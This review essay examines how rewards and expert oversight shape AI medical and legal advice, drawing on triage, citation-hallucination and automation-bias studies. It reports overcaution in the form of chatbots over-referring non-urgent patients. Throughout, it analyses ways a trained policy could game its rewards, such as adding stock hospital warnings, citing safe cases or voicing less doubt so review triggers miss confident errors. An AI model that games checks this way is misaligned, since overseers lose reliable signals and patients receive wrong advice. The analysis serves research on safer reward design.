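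With k = 4 and a good doctor available the same day, a might be 0.5 and the threshold 90%. For someone who has no doctor and will get worse without help, a might be −1 and the threshold 60%. This difference is the strongest argument against training every policy to be as cautious as possible. But at a threshold of 60%, as many as two in five of the least certain answers will be wrong, and the people who receive them have nobody to catch the mistake.

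*IyawoBench v2.0* (Gabriel and Olawuyi, 2026) measured over-referral with 200 synthetic cases based on patients at Nigerian primary care clinics. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent all 100 emergencies to hospital immediately, but of the 40 patients the clinic could treat, it kept only 21 there. It also sent 85% of the patients who needed a same-day referral straight to hospital. Llama 3.3 70B also recognized every emergency and kept 31 of the 40 at the clinic, so at least some over-referral was avoidable. The researchers work for a company that sells clinical AI in Nigeria, and the sample is small.

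In the same test, a rule that refers everyone immediately beat all three language models when the scoring penalized missed emergencies very heavily and needless referrals lightly. A reward with those penalties could teach a policy to stop distinguishing between patients. *LLM-Guided Evolution for Medical Decision Pipelines* (2026) guards against this by rejecting any triage program that is right less than half the time. This protection depends on the mix of cases. Half of the IyawoBench cases were emergencies, so the refer-everyone rule would barely pass.

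Over-referral also occurs in systems that people use. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found over-referral rates of 8% to 29% and under-referral rates of 2% to 17%. In one reviewed study, 60% of over-referred users intended to follow the tool's advice.

The same tool can refer too few urgent cases and too many non-urgent ones. ChatGPT Health missed half of the emergencies and, according to DHInsights (2026), sent roughly 65% of non-urgent cases to a doctor. Making it more cautious overall would catch more emergencies but send even more non-urgent cases to doctors. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examined 400 real conversations from four countries in the Global South and rated 128 as high-risk. In 56 of those, ChatGPT failed to refer the user to a professional or played down how urgent the problem was. Failing to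 refer users is therefore a danger even where doctors are scarce.

Comparable figures for legal advice are harder to find. The figures for needless abstentions in Demir's test come closest, but they concern a lawyer's research rather than advice to a tenant who can't afford a lawyer.

People may also lose trust in a cautious adviser. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), a study in urban India, participants read conversations with two chatbots. Many found the chatbot that declined to prescribe medication less useful and saw its advice to rest as doing nothing. Declining may still have been the right medical decision, so their reaction doesn't justify rewarding a chatbot for prescribing.

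It is better to reward agents for giving whatever help is safe alongside a referral. An agent can tell a patient on warfarin to stop taking ibuprofen while sending them to hospital. It can tell a tenant which documents to keep and when the court needs a reply, even if only a lawyer can judge the case. A rubric should credit both the help and the referral, so that the agent can't earn full reward by referring people without helping them.

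## How reliable the advice is when people use it

Most of the scores so far come from a judge or an expert who only reads the answer. A patient or client also has to describe the problem, understand the advice and act on it, and can fail at any of these steps. Studies of people using medical and legal AI measure some of these failures, but they can rarely link one to a reward because companies seldom disclose how they trained their products. Readers can still work out which rewards could have detected a failure.

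### From complete records to conversations

Given a complete record, the best current models diagnose common conditions very reliably. *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (Xia, 2026) tested models on 400 real cases from a Shanghai hospital, each rewritten in six styles, including anxious, very polite and dialect versions, with the facts unchanged. GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon gave the right diagnosis in 96.7% to 99.3% of cases, whatever the style. Xia made the test easier by leaving out incomplete records and cases without a definite diagnosis.

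Xia's results also suggest that rewarding keywords is risky. Researchers often check whether an answer preserves the facts of a case by counting expected terms. This measure of information fell by 6.85 percentage points with the unusual styles, although the diagnoses hardly changed. The models had repeated the patients' own words instead of the clinical terms, which a keyword reward would have penalized.

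The developers of these models have not disclosed the rewards they used in training, but Xia included one pair of models with a known difference. Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 1.5 4B are the same size, but only MedGemma had extra medical training. MedGemma was 54% to 58% accurate on the Chinese cases, compared with 63% to 66% for Gemma. The experiment can't show whether a reward, some other part of the training or trouble with the required output format caused the gap.

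Accuracy falls sharply when members of the public have to supply the facts. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomized study by Bean and colleagues in which chatbots working directly from written cases found a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. Ordinary people working through the cases with the same chatbots did so 34.5% of the time, no better than a control group who used whatever sources they liked. The study used general-purpose models and did not vary their training, so it does not show which reward would have done better.

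Some of the loss occurs on the way into the chatbot and some on the way out. According to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, people under-report their symptoms and also misapply advice that is correct. Suppose, purely for illustration, that people pass on the necessary facts 60% of the time and correctly use a good answer 60% of the time. The overall success rate is then

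0.949 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.34

which is close to the observed figure. Raising the model's own accuracy to 99% would lift the result only to 36%, while raising either of the human steps to 80% would lift it to 46%. A developer who trains only on complete written cases is therefore working on the step with the least left to gain.

A chatbot can reduce the first loss by asking questions. Breda and colleagues, most of them at Google, randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users with real symptoms to five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user lead, as consumer chatbots normally do. The other four had instructions to ask for more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. An answer counted as correct if its five suggestions included the diagnosis the user reported receiving from a health professional. The four interviewing versions were on average 27.6%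 more accurate than the user-led one. Accuracy was 77.5% for versions that asked the standard questions doctors learn in training and 72.1% for versions that chose their own questions, a difference that could be due to chance.

All five versions used the same model, so the improvement came from instructions rather than training. Google has not disclosed the model's rewards, and the result can't show why the model asks too few questions by default. Only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis, and some may have remembered it wrongly. The study measured the chatbot's list rather than what users concluded from it, so its 77.5% is not comparable with the 34.5% in Bean's study.

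A judge that grades one reply to a complete case can't detect failures that occur because a person leaves out facts or misreads the advice. ProMed's reward for questions can detect the first kind, because its simulated patient holds facts back until the agent asks. Detecting the second kind requires a reward that depends on what the person does next. For example, the simulated patient could state what it would do at the end of a practice consultation, and a program could compare that with the right course of action. But a language model playing a patient probably misreads advice less often than a frightened person does, so some failures would still go unnoticed.

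Researchers know little about whether people follow a chatbot's advice. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of published studies, notes that the evidence rests largely on what people say they intend to do. Warnings don't seem to help them decide. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, found that structured information about risks lowered trust in chatbots but did not make people more confident about when to rely on them. This is another reason to give an agent little or no reward for a disclaimer alone.

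### How the scoring changes a triage result

The finding that ChatGPT Health recommended emergency care in only 48% of clear emergencies comes from 64 answers about two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. In a separate check on four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, the tool missed no emergencies in 128 answers. It seems to recognize textbook emergencies but underrate conditions that are dangerous because they may get worse.

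The objection that the test's format caused the failures has changed. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) no longer argue that natural conversation restores performance. They gave the 60 original cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not to ChatGPT Health, and varied the wording of the cases and the form of the answers. The last column covers only the four cases behind the 48% figure.

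| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable answers, all cases | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's own style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's own style | One of four letters | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The answers behind the 50% were less alarming than the number, although it appears to confirm the original result. For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, the models typically told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones at once, to see someone that day, and to go to an emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. Two judge models then had to reduce this plan to one of four levels, and often chose "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours". Across all the free-text answers, 60% gave advice that depended on something the patient had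 yet to find out, and 37% asked the patient a question.

A physician who read 23 of the answers considered 20 safe. On 15 disputed answers, the physician chose an urgency within the test's accepted range only six times, so part of the measured error is disagreement among doctors. One physician's review of a small sample, chosen to include hard cases, is too little evidence to call the models safe. The models date from the first half of 2026, and their training rewards are undisclosed.

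The safety of a conditional plan depends on whether the patient has a meter and uses it, which a reward for a single reply doesn't measure. A judge that must assign one level of urgency penalizes the plan and teaches the policy to stop asking. If the judge gives credit for any mention of an emergency department, the policy can add "go to hospital if it gets worse" to every answer. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend that tests include further turns with prewritten replies, in which the patient reports a reading and the model has to commit to a recommendation. The same script could supply a training reward based on the final recommendation.

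Results from other triage tests vary widely. In the pilot study *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, ChatGPT and Gemini recognized all five emergencies among ten cases, which are too few to estimate an error rate. *Large language models for late-life depression* reports that ChatGPT rated the urgency too low in 10.0% of its 90 answers, Gemini in 15.6% and the Chinese chatbot Doubao in 22.2%. The chatbots differed less in how often they rated it too high, from 7.8% to 11.1%. The companies that make these products haven't published the rewards used to train them, so the differences can't be traced to reward design.

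Some failures may not involve the model's training. ChatGPT Health can show a banner with a crisis line to people who mention suicidal thoughts. In one case, the banner appeared in all 16 conversations without laboratory results and in none of the 16 that added normal results, although the patient was at the same risk. The banner is part of the platform, not the written reply, so a judge that reads only the reply would not notice that it was missing, and a better reward for the reply might not restore it.

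The US government's chatbot, America.gov, is a similar case. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, the physician Gounder (2026) describes an informal test for CBS News in which 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects drew both right and wrong answers. Because one doctor chose the questions, the test can reveal errors but can't establish how common they are. *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) reports that the chatbot was developed with help from Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok. It is unknown how those models' training affected the answers. *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the chatbot stopped answering certain political questions soon after its launch. Such a quick change more likely came from new instructions or filters than from retraining,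 and an error in a health answer could also come from instructions or filters.

### Error rates of legal research tools

Law has fewer studies of ordinary users and more of professional tools. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), the standard reference, tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that search legal databases before answering. The companies had advertised their tools as avoiding invented material, but each tool hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions. GPT-4 without such a search hallucinated more often.

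LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out that these figures are now mainly of historical interest because the researchers tested older versions of the products. Newer results concern general models and are not reassuring. Demir reports, citing *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), that citation errors did not fall consistently over eight generations of ChatGPT models. GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best GPT-4o release from mid-2024. But GPT-5.1 is about a year old, so the trend may not extend to the latest models.

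Models also seem to cite statutes more accurately than precedents. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), 14.8% of references to statutes were wrong or invented, compared with 66.9% of references to precedents. Supplying the text of the law lowered the error rate for every model tested.

A summary of the Magesh study on infoDOCKET (2024) distinguishes incorrect answers, which get the law or a fact wrong, from misgrounded answers, which describe the law correctly but cite a source that doesn't support it. A reward for the right conclusion can catch many incorrect answers but gives full marks to misgrounded ones. T-Tech's precision score would be more likely to catch those, since it compares each claim with the evidence the agent retrieved. The makers of the legal tools have not said whether they use anything like it.

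### Real cases cited for the wrong point

Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, keeps a database of court matters in which a party relied on material invented by AI. It held 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By October 19, 2026, Demir reports, it held 2,203 matters, of which 1,264 dated from 2026. The count cannot be read as an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write, and courts have also become more alert. The legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn, quoted in Willison (2025), analyzed the database and found that people without a lawyer account for most of the cases in the United States.

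In 933 of the 2,203 matters, or 42%, someone cited a real authority for a point it does not support. Misrepresented and invented authorities often appear together. A lawyer's filing in the UK case *Munir*, from November 2025, contained one invented case and four misrepresented ones, and led to a referral to the lawyers' professional body.

In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a filing that shows why the second problem is harder to catch. A lawyer cited real cases but attributed quotations to them that did not exist. After someone pointed this out, he submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but left his inaccurate account of the cases unchanged. He chaired his firm's subcommittee on AI, so he almost certainly knew the risk, and over 200 of the firm's staff had received training. The judge fined him $2,500 but did not penalize the firm.

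| Check | What can do it | First version | "Corrected" version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cited case exists | Program | Pass | Pass |
| The quoted words appear in it | Program | Fail | Nothing left to check |
| The case supports the argument | Someone who reads both | Fail | Fail |

The correction removed the only fault a program could have found. A policy rewarded by the first two checks could also learn to avoid such faults, by citing well-known cases and paraphrasing them instead of quoting. Its arguments might be no better even though all its citations would be genuine.

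A program can look up a case name and number in a database and search the judgment for a quoted sentence. These checks don't show whether the case supports the particular argument it is cited for. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that support depends on the jurisdiction, date, court, stage of the proceedings and standing of the source, as well as on what the source says. Suppose a tenant argues that a landlord's text message was not valid notice, and cites a real case in which notice by email failed. A program can check that the case comes from the right state and perhaps that no later court has overruled it. But if the lease in that case required notice on paper, and the tenant's lease doesn't say how notice must be given, the case may not help the tenant. Someone has to read both leases and decide whether the difference matters.

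A judge model can try to check whether a cited case supports an argument, but it may rely on its memory of the case instead of the text. When Demir showed models only the citation of a case, without the passage that cited it, the strongest picked the right holding about three times out of four. A judge with that much prior knowledge can recognize a case and approve the citation without checking whether the case supports this particular argument. Developers can test for this by giving the judge real cases cited for arguments they don't support and counting how many it accepts.

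Tools that search a legal database don't remove the need for such checks. In *Mercante v. Tarzia*, decided in October 2026, a US federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. The admission alone does not show whether the tool misstated its sources or the author misused a sound answer. A reward that scores only the tool's answer could detect the tool's error but not the author's.

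### When the user's premise is false

People often bring a mistaken belief to an adviser, and a chatbot may build on it instead of correcting it. The ChatGPT Health test examined something similar by adding remarks such as a friend's opinion that the symptoms were nothing serious. In cases where doctors would accept either of two levels of urgency, such remarks raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. Just over half of the changes were towards less urgent care. The harm was limited because 30 of the 32 changed recommendations were still acceptable, and the remarks had no significant effect on cases with one clear answer.

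In law, the closest measure is how often Demir's generative models picked a holding when none was right, which was in 38% to 86% of cases. Each question suggests that one of the holdings fits, but the models could also choose "none of these", an option that a real user's question doesn't offer. Tests with more natural questions are still small. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) uses 317 questions, of which only 13 have a false premise, so a single answer changes the error rate on those by almost eight percentage points. According to infoDOCKET, the professional tools can sometimes detect a mistaken premise.

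Demir's is also one of the few cases in which the training is known. He trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 10,000 of these questions, using either the correct answers or the probabilities given by Jev, the most cautious of the decision models.

| Training | Picked a holding when none was right | Abstained when one was right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.8% | 58.1% |
| Jev's probabilities | 31.2% | 24.6% |
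| Correct answers | 38.1% | 7.2% |

Both kinds of training made the model more useful overall but also more willing to accept a false assumption. The balance between these effects depended on the training data, and training on correct answers produced the boldest version. Demir trained each copy only once and without rewards, but the experiment links the acceptance of false assumptions to a known training signal, which tests of commercial products can't do.

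People without a lawyer are probably most at risk. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) warns that they often rely on popular misconceptions when describing their problem, and that a model may base its answer on them. The paper does not measure how often this happens. A tenant might write, "My landlord has to give me 90 days' notice, so how do I ask for it?" when the law requires only 30. A polite, well-organized letter asking for 90 days could fully satisfy a rubric for clarity, tone and completeness. The tenant may also rate it highly, so a reward based on user ratings would favour it over a correction. T-Tech's precision score would catch the mistake if the reply stated the 90-day rule as a fact, but might not if the letter only asked for 90 days. The most reliable remedy is a criterion written for that prompt, such as "tells the tenant that the notice period is 30 days".

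GRPO can also miss this effect because it compares answers to the same prompt. If a friend's reassurance leads the policy to recommend less urgent care in every attempt, all the attempts get the same reward and training does not correct the policy. To detect the effect, developers would have to pair each case with a copy that includes the reassurance, and lower the reward if the recommendation changes without a medical reason. They would also need cases in which the user's belief is true, because otherwise the policy could get a high reward by always contradicting the user.

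## Oversight by doctors and lawyers

A doctor or lawyer who reviews an agent's advice can catch mistakes that remain after training, and developers can use the corrections to improve the reward. The expert can watch the conversation live, approve the advice before it goes out, read a sample of conversations afterwards, or take over when an alarm goes off. These arrangements take very different amounts of the expert's time, and each lets through different errors.

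### Watching live

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested live supervision at a primary care clinic in Boston. AMIE, Google's system for medical conversations, took histories by text chat from patients who had booked urgent appointments, then presented possible diagnoses for them to discuss with their doctor. One hundred patients completed the chat, and 98 of them then saw a doctor. AMIE ran on Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 models, with instructions that clinicians had helped refine. The models had no extra medical training, so the results can't be attributed to a medical reward.

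A physician followed each chat on a shared screen, out of the patient's sight, and had to interrupt in any of four situations:

- There was an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else.
- The chat caused the patient significant distress.
- The physician saw a potential for clinical harm.
- The patient asked to stop.

No physician stopped a chat, but physicians added to chats three times: once to rule out an emergency by asking about symptoms, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians corrected or added to up to six chats, possibly because it counts corrections differently.

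With no stops in 100 chats, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The patients were fairly low-risk, since clinic staff had screened out emergencies and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health complaints. The patients also knew a doctor was watching, which may have changed what they typed.

Live supervision is poorly suited to catching a wrong diagnosis. AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses lacked the final diagnosis in 10 of the 98 cases, and the supervisors stopped none of those chats. They could hardly have known the diagnosis was missing, because reviewers determined it from records eight weeks later, often using test results that didn't exist at the time of the chat.

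Having a physician watch every chat also saves doctors no time, because it occupies that physician throughout and the patient then sees another doctor. The second doctor received the transcript and could have provided a further check, but in 16 of 60 completed surveys the doctor had not had a chance to read it. Doctors found the transcript helpful in 75% of the other 44 surveys, and in 57% they thought it had probably or definitely changed what they did.

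Google announced in October 2026 that The Lancet had published the study. The announcement's title, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026), is a stronger claim than the study's design supports. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients who used AMIE fared better than they would have without it. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study.

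### Approving advice before release

Google has also tested a version of AMIE that lets the doctor review the case later (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*). AMIE interviews the patient without giving any personal diagnosis or advice, and a second program checks each message for advice before it goes out. AMIE then writes a clinical note and a draft message to the patient. The doctor sees both beside the transcript, edits them, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

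Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios, and the overseeing doctors approved AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of them. A review took doctors about 40% less time than a full consultation by text. However, the consultation times came from an earlier study, and the saving over an ordinary appointment may be smaller because typing is slower than talking. Doctors also found the reviews demanding, partly because AMIE's notes were long.

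The overseeing doctors' edits rarely improved the diagnosis. Independent physicians rated the list of possible diagnoses as better after editing in 6.7% of scenarios and worse in 21.7%. They considered the overseeing doctor's decision appropriate in only half of the scenarios, and most often objected to how the doctor had edited the notes. The overseeing doctors also had billing and other readers in mind, which may explain some of the disagreement.

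A reviewer can correct a mistake in the draft much more easily than supply information that never came up in the conversation. AMIE asked about 64% of the warning signs that the scenario writers had listed, more than either group of human clinicians, but a doctor who spots a missing question still has to contact the patient to get the answer. Other errors are visible in the transcript but not in the note. In one scenario, AMIE missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely.

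Approval is also the normal arrangement in law, where a lawyer reads a draft and signs it. The lawyer sees the finished argument and its citations, and checking them takes as long as reading the cited cases. A hurried lawyer will not notice when a cited case is real but doesn't support the argument.

### Sampling and triggers

Some services send the reply first and have an expert check it shortly afterwards. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot from the French company Alan. A general practitioner must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes, and can edit a reply or take over the conversation. A wrong answer can therefore apparently go uncorrected for 15 minutes, which is acceptable for a rash but not for chest pain.

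Reading a sample of finished conversations is cheaper and works well for common faults. In Boston, the researchers paused after the first ten patients and read all the transcripts before recruiting more. Sampling often misses rare errors. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a dangerous mistake, a sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of including one. The review also comes too late to protect the patient in that conversation, and a transcript doesn't show what happened to the patient afterwards.

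Triggers take the least time because the expert sees only the conversations that a program or the agent itself has flagged. ASHABot, which answers questions from community health workers in India, sends those it can't answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply. This works when the system can identify the questions it can't answer. But in the Boston data, AMIE's confidence in its diagnoses rose during the chat whether or not they were right, and Brodeur and colleagues found no link between its confidence and its accuracy. A trigger set to go off at low confidence would have missed many of its errors.

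### Whether experts catch wrong advice

All four arrangements depend on experts rejecting wrong answers when they see them. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it, makes this doubtful.

The randomized trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole difference came from the three cases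 with errors, the wrong advice lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points.

Experience helps doctors catch an AI's mistakes, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

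| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A crossover trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found much less harm. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and in 12 cases a pathologist who had been right without the model adopted its error. Pathologists had the tissue in front of them and could check the suggestion directly. This may partly explain the result, since *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. If so, a legal argument that rests on five long judgments is poorly suited to quick approval.

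*AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and showing them visual explanations did not remove the effect.

Doctors also ignore good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians scored a median of 76% with access to a language model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it. So an expert's rejection of advice is also an imperfect sign that the advice was wrong.

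These experiments mostly measure what *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls commission errors, where someone follows bad advice. Omission errors, where someone fails to act because the machine didn't prompt them, may matter more when a doctor approves a draft that lacks a warning.

Court records show that AI errors get past experienced lawyers, but not how often. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) describes a senior Australian barrister who apologized to the Supreme Court of Victoria after citing non-existent judgments in a murder case. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students, and those who had come across invented citations said they checked more often. The same paper tested models on Indian law and found that confident errors reached 31.7%, and that the models were particularly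 weak on recent changes to statutes. A lawyer who learned the old rule may find errors about these changes especially convincing.

### Approvals as training labels

When a qualified expert approves an agent's answer, the approval can be recorded as a label of 1 for a good answer, with no extra work. How informative that label is depends on what makes experts approve. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions alone. The physicians then saw a model's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

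The table shows how often they switched to the model's answer when it differed from their own in correctness.

| Model's answer | A source seemed to support it | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Right (physician first wrong) | 76.9% | 34.0% |
| Wrong (physician first right) | 65.2% | 8.0% |

If each switch counted as an approval worth 1, a wrong answer with a convincing source would receive an average reward of 0.65, while a right answer without one would receive 0.34. Training on these labels would teach a policy to attach sources that look supportive, but would only partly teach it to be right. The comparison is rough because the bottom row is based on 48 decisions and the physicians who were wrong at first differ from those who were right. The same physicians also judged the sources, so they may have rated sources more favorably when the answer had already persuaded them.

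A second drawback of approvals for GRPO is that a doctor normally sees one draft per patient, not a group. Even if doctors rated eight drafts per patient and approved each one independently 93.3% of the time, 57% of the groups would contain only approvals and produce no training signal.

Edits seem more promising because developers could train a reward model on pairs of original and edited versions. But in Google's study with actors, assuming that the edited version is always better would have been wrong about the diagnosis in 13 scenarios and right in 4.

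Developers can get better labels by asking the expert to answer before seeing the agent's answer. This takes longer, so it suits a sample of cases. Developers can also plant errors in drafts that the software will never send, and count how many the reviewers reject. Suppose reviewers reject 60% of planted errors and approve 95% of sound drafts, so their error rates are 40% on flawed drafts and 5% on sound ones. If these mistakes are random, the approvals provide 1 − 0.40 − 0.05, or 55%, of the training signal that error-free reviews would.

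### Turning corrections into criteria

A correction is more useful than an approval because it identifies the fault. The three remarks by the Boston supervisors could each become a criterion.

| Correction | Possible criterion |
|---|---|
| Asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency | Asks about those symptoms before listing diagnoses |
| Explained when to seek emergency care | Names the changes that should send this patient to hospital |
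| Corrected the date of an operation | Places past events correctly relative to today's date |

A second expert should first confirm that the correction was right, given how often edits made AMIE's diagnoses worse. Developers then need to check that the judge fails the original answer on the new criterion and passes the corrected one. They also have to decide which other prompts the criterion applies to. "Says when to seek emergency care" makes sense for abdominal pain but would encourage stock warnings if applied to every prompt. T-Tech takes a similar approach in customer support, using ten yes-or-no checks.

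When an agent makes a mistake because it lacked a fact, adding the fact to its documents is quicker and safer than training the agent on the correction. ASHABot's nurse-midwives add to its knowledge base in this way whenever they answer a question. Developers should also keep some corrections out of training to test later whether the agent has learned the general point or only the cases it was trained on.

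### When experts review only flagged cases

Experts can correct errors only in the conversations they review. Suppose 50 of 1,000 conversations contain a serious error, and a trigger flags 100 for review, including 20 of those 50. Experts correct the 20, but the other 30 are among the 900 conversations that nobody reads. If developers treat unflagged conversations as good, the policy trains on 30 bad answers as if experts had approved them.

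If experts review only the cases where the policy expresses doubt, its confident mistakes go uncorrected. If handing a case to an expert also lowers the reward, the policy can get a higher reward by expressing less doubt.

Developers can correct for this by having experts review a random sample of the unflagged conversations. If experts read 90 of the 900, they should find about three errors, and counting each one ten times gives an estimate of 30. Developers can use the same weights in training, so that the unflagged cases count in proportion to their real number. The estimate is imprecise, because three observed errors are compatible with a true total of anywhere from about 6 to 88, but it still shows that the trigger misses many errors.

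Patients are also selected before anyone opens the chat. The Boston study excluded those who were pregnant or had suicidal thoughts, so it can't provide corrections about either.

### Who answers for the advice

The professional who signs usually carries the responsibility. In US federal courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires whoever signs a filing to certify, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in law. In early cases about invented citations, lawyers often told the court they hadn't known AI could make things up. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* argues that such errors are a foreseeable engineering risk, which would justify a stricter standard of diligence for lawyers. The argument seems to apply at least as strongly to the companies that build the tools.

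Google's approval system likewise leaves the overseeing doctor accountable for the decision. This makes responsibility clear, but doctors must answer for a consultation they didn't conduct, after spending less time on the case and reading a draft that may bias their judgment.

Licensing rules limit who may give advice and where. One Boston patient completed the chat with AMIE, but the clinic had to cancel her video appointment because she was outside Massachusetts. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), a study of how Reddit users check AI legal advice, notes that the rules against practising law without a licence differ between jurisdictions. It also says that the legal status of a model's advice and the division of liability among the companies involved are uncertain.

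Medical-device law depends partly on who receives the advice. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some US software that makes recommendations to health professionals does not count as a medical device if they can independently review the basis for a recommendation and need not rely mainly on the software. Advice given directly to patients isn't covered. The exception rests on the assumption that showing professionals the basis protects them, but physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues gave up right answers most readily when the sources looked good.

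*AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems* (2025) cites Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems and explicitly names automation bias, or excessive reliance on their output. The requirement does not cover tools outside the high-risk category. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, protection comes mainly from professional rules, device law and ordinary liability.

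### Direct advice to the public

The best argument for letting agents advise people without an expert is that experts are scarce, and a system that needs a doctor for every chat can't help someone who has no doctor. The trials also raise doubts about how much the expert adds. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 randomized trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they used it for a first or a second opinion. However, the doctors using AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

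However, those trials used written cases that already contained the facts. In the Boston clinic, independent physicians judged AMIE's treatment plans to be as safe as the doctors' but less practical and less cost-effective. The doctors had the advantage of examining the patient, reading the records and seeing AMIE's transcript, and a patient advised by an unsupervised AI has no one to do any of that. Brodeur and colleagues add that patients can't be expected to oversee the AI themselves, since earlier studies found that they don't reliably recognize bad medical advice.

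Unsupervised errors are also harder to learn from, because no expert sends back a correction. *Credible, Not Always Correct* notes that people who rely on AI legal advice privately never appear in its data, and warns that someone facing domestic violence may place particular trust in a chatbot.

Brodeur and colleagues expect further supervised studies to identify which cases an agent could handle alone. Starting with supervised studies is sensible, as long as they include a comparison group and measure patient outcomes. For people who would otherwise wait months or get no advice, the fair comparison is with that alternative, and a randomized trial could make it.
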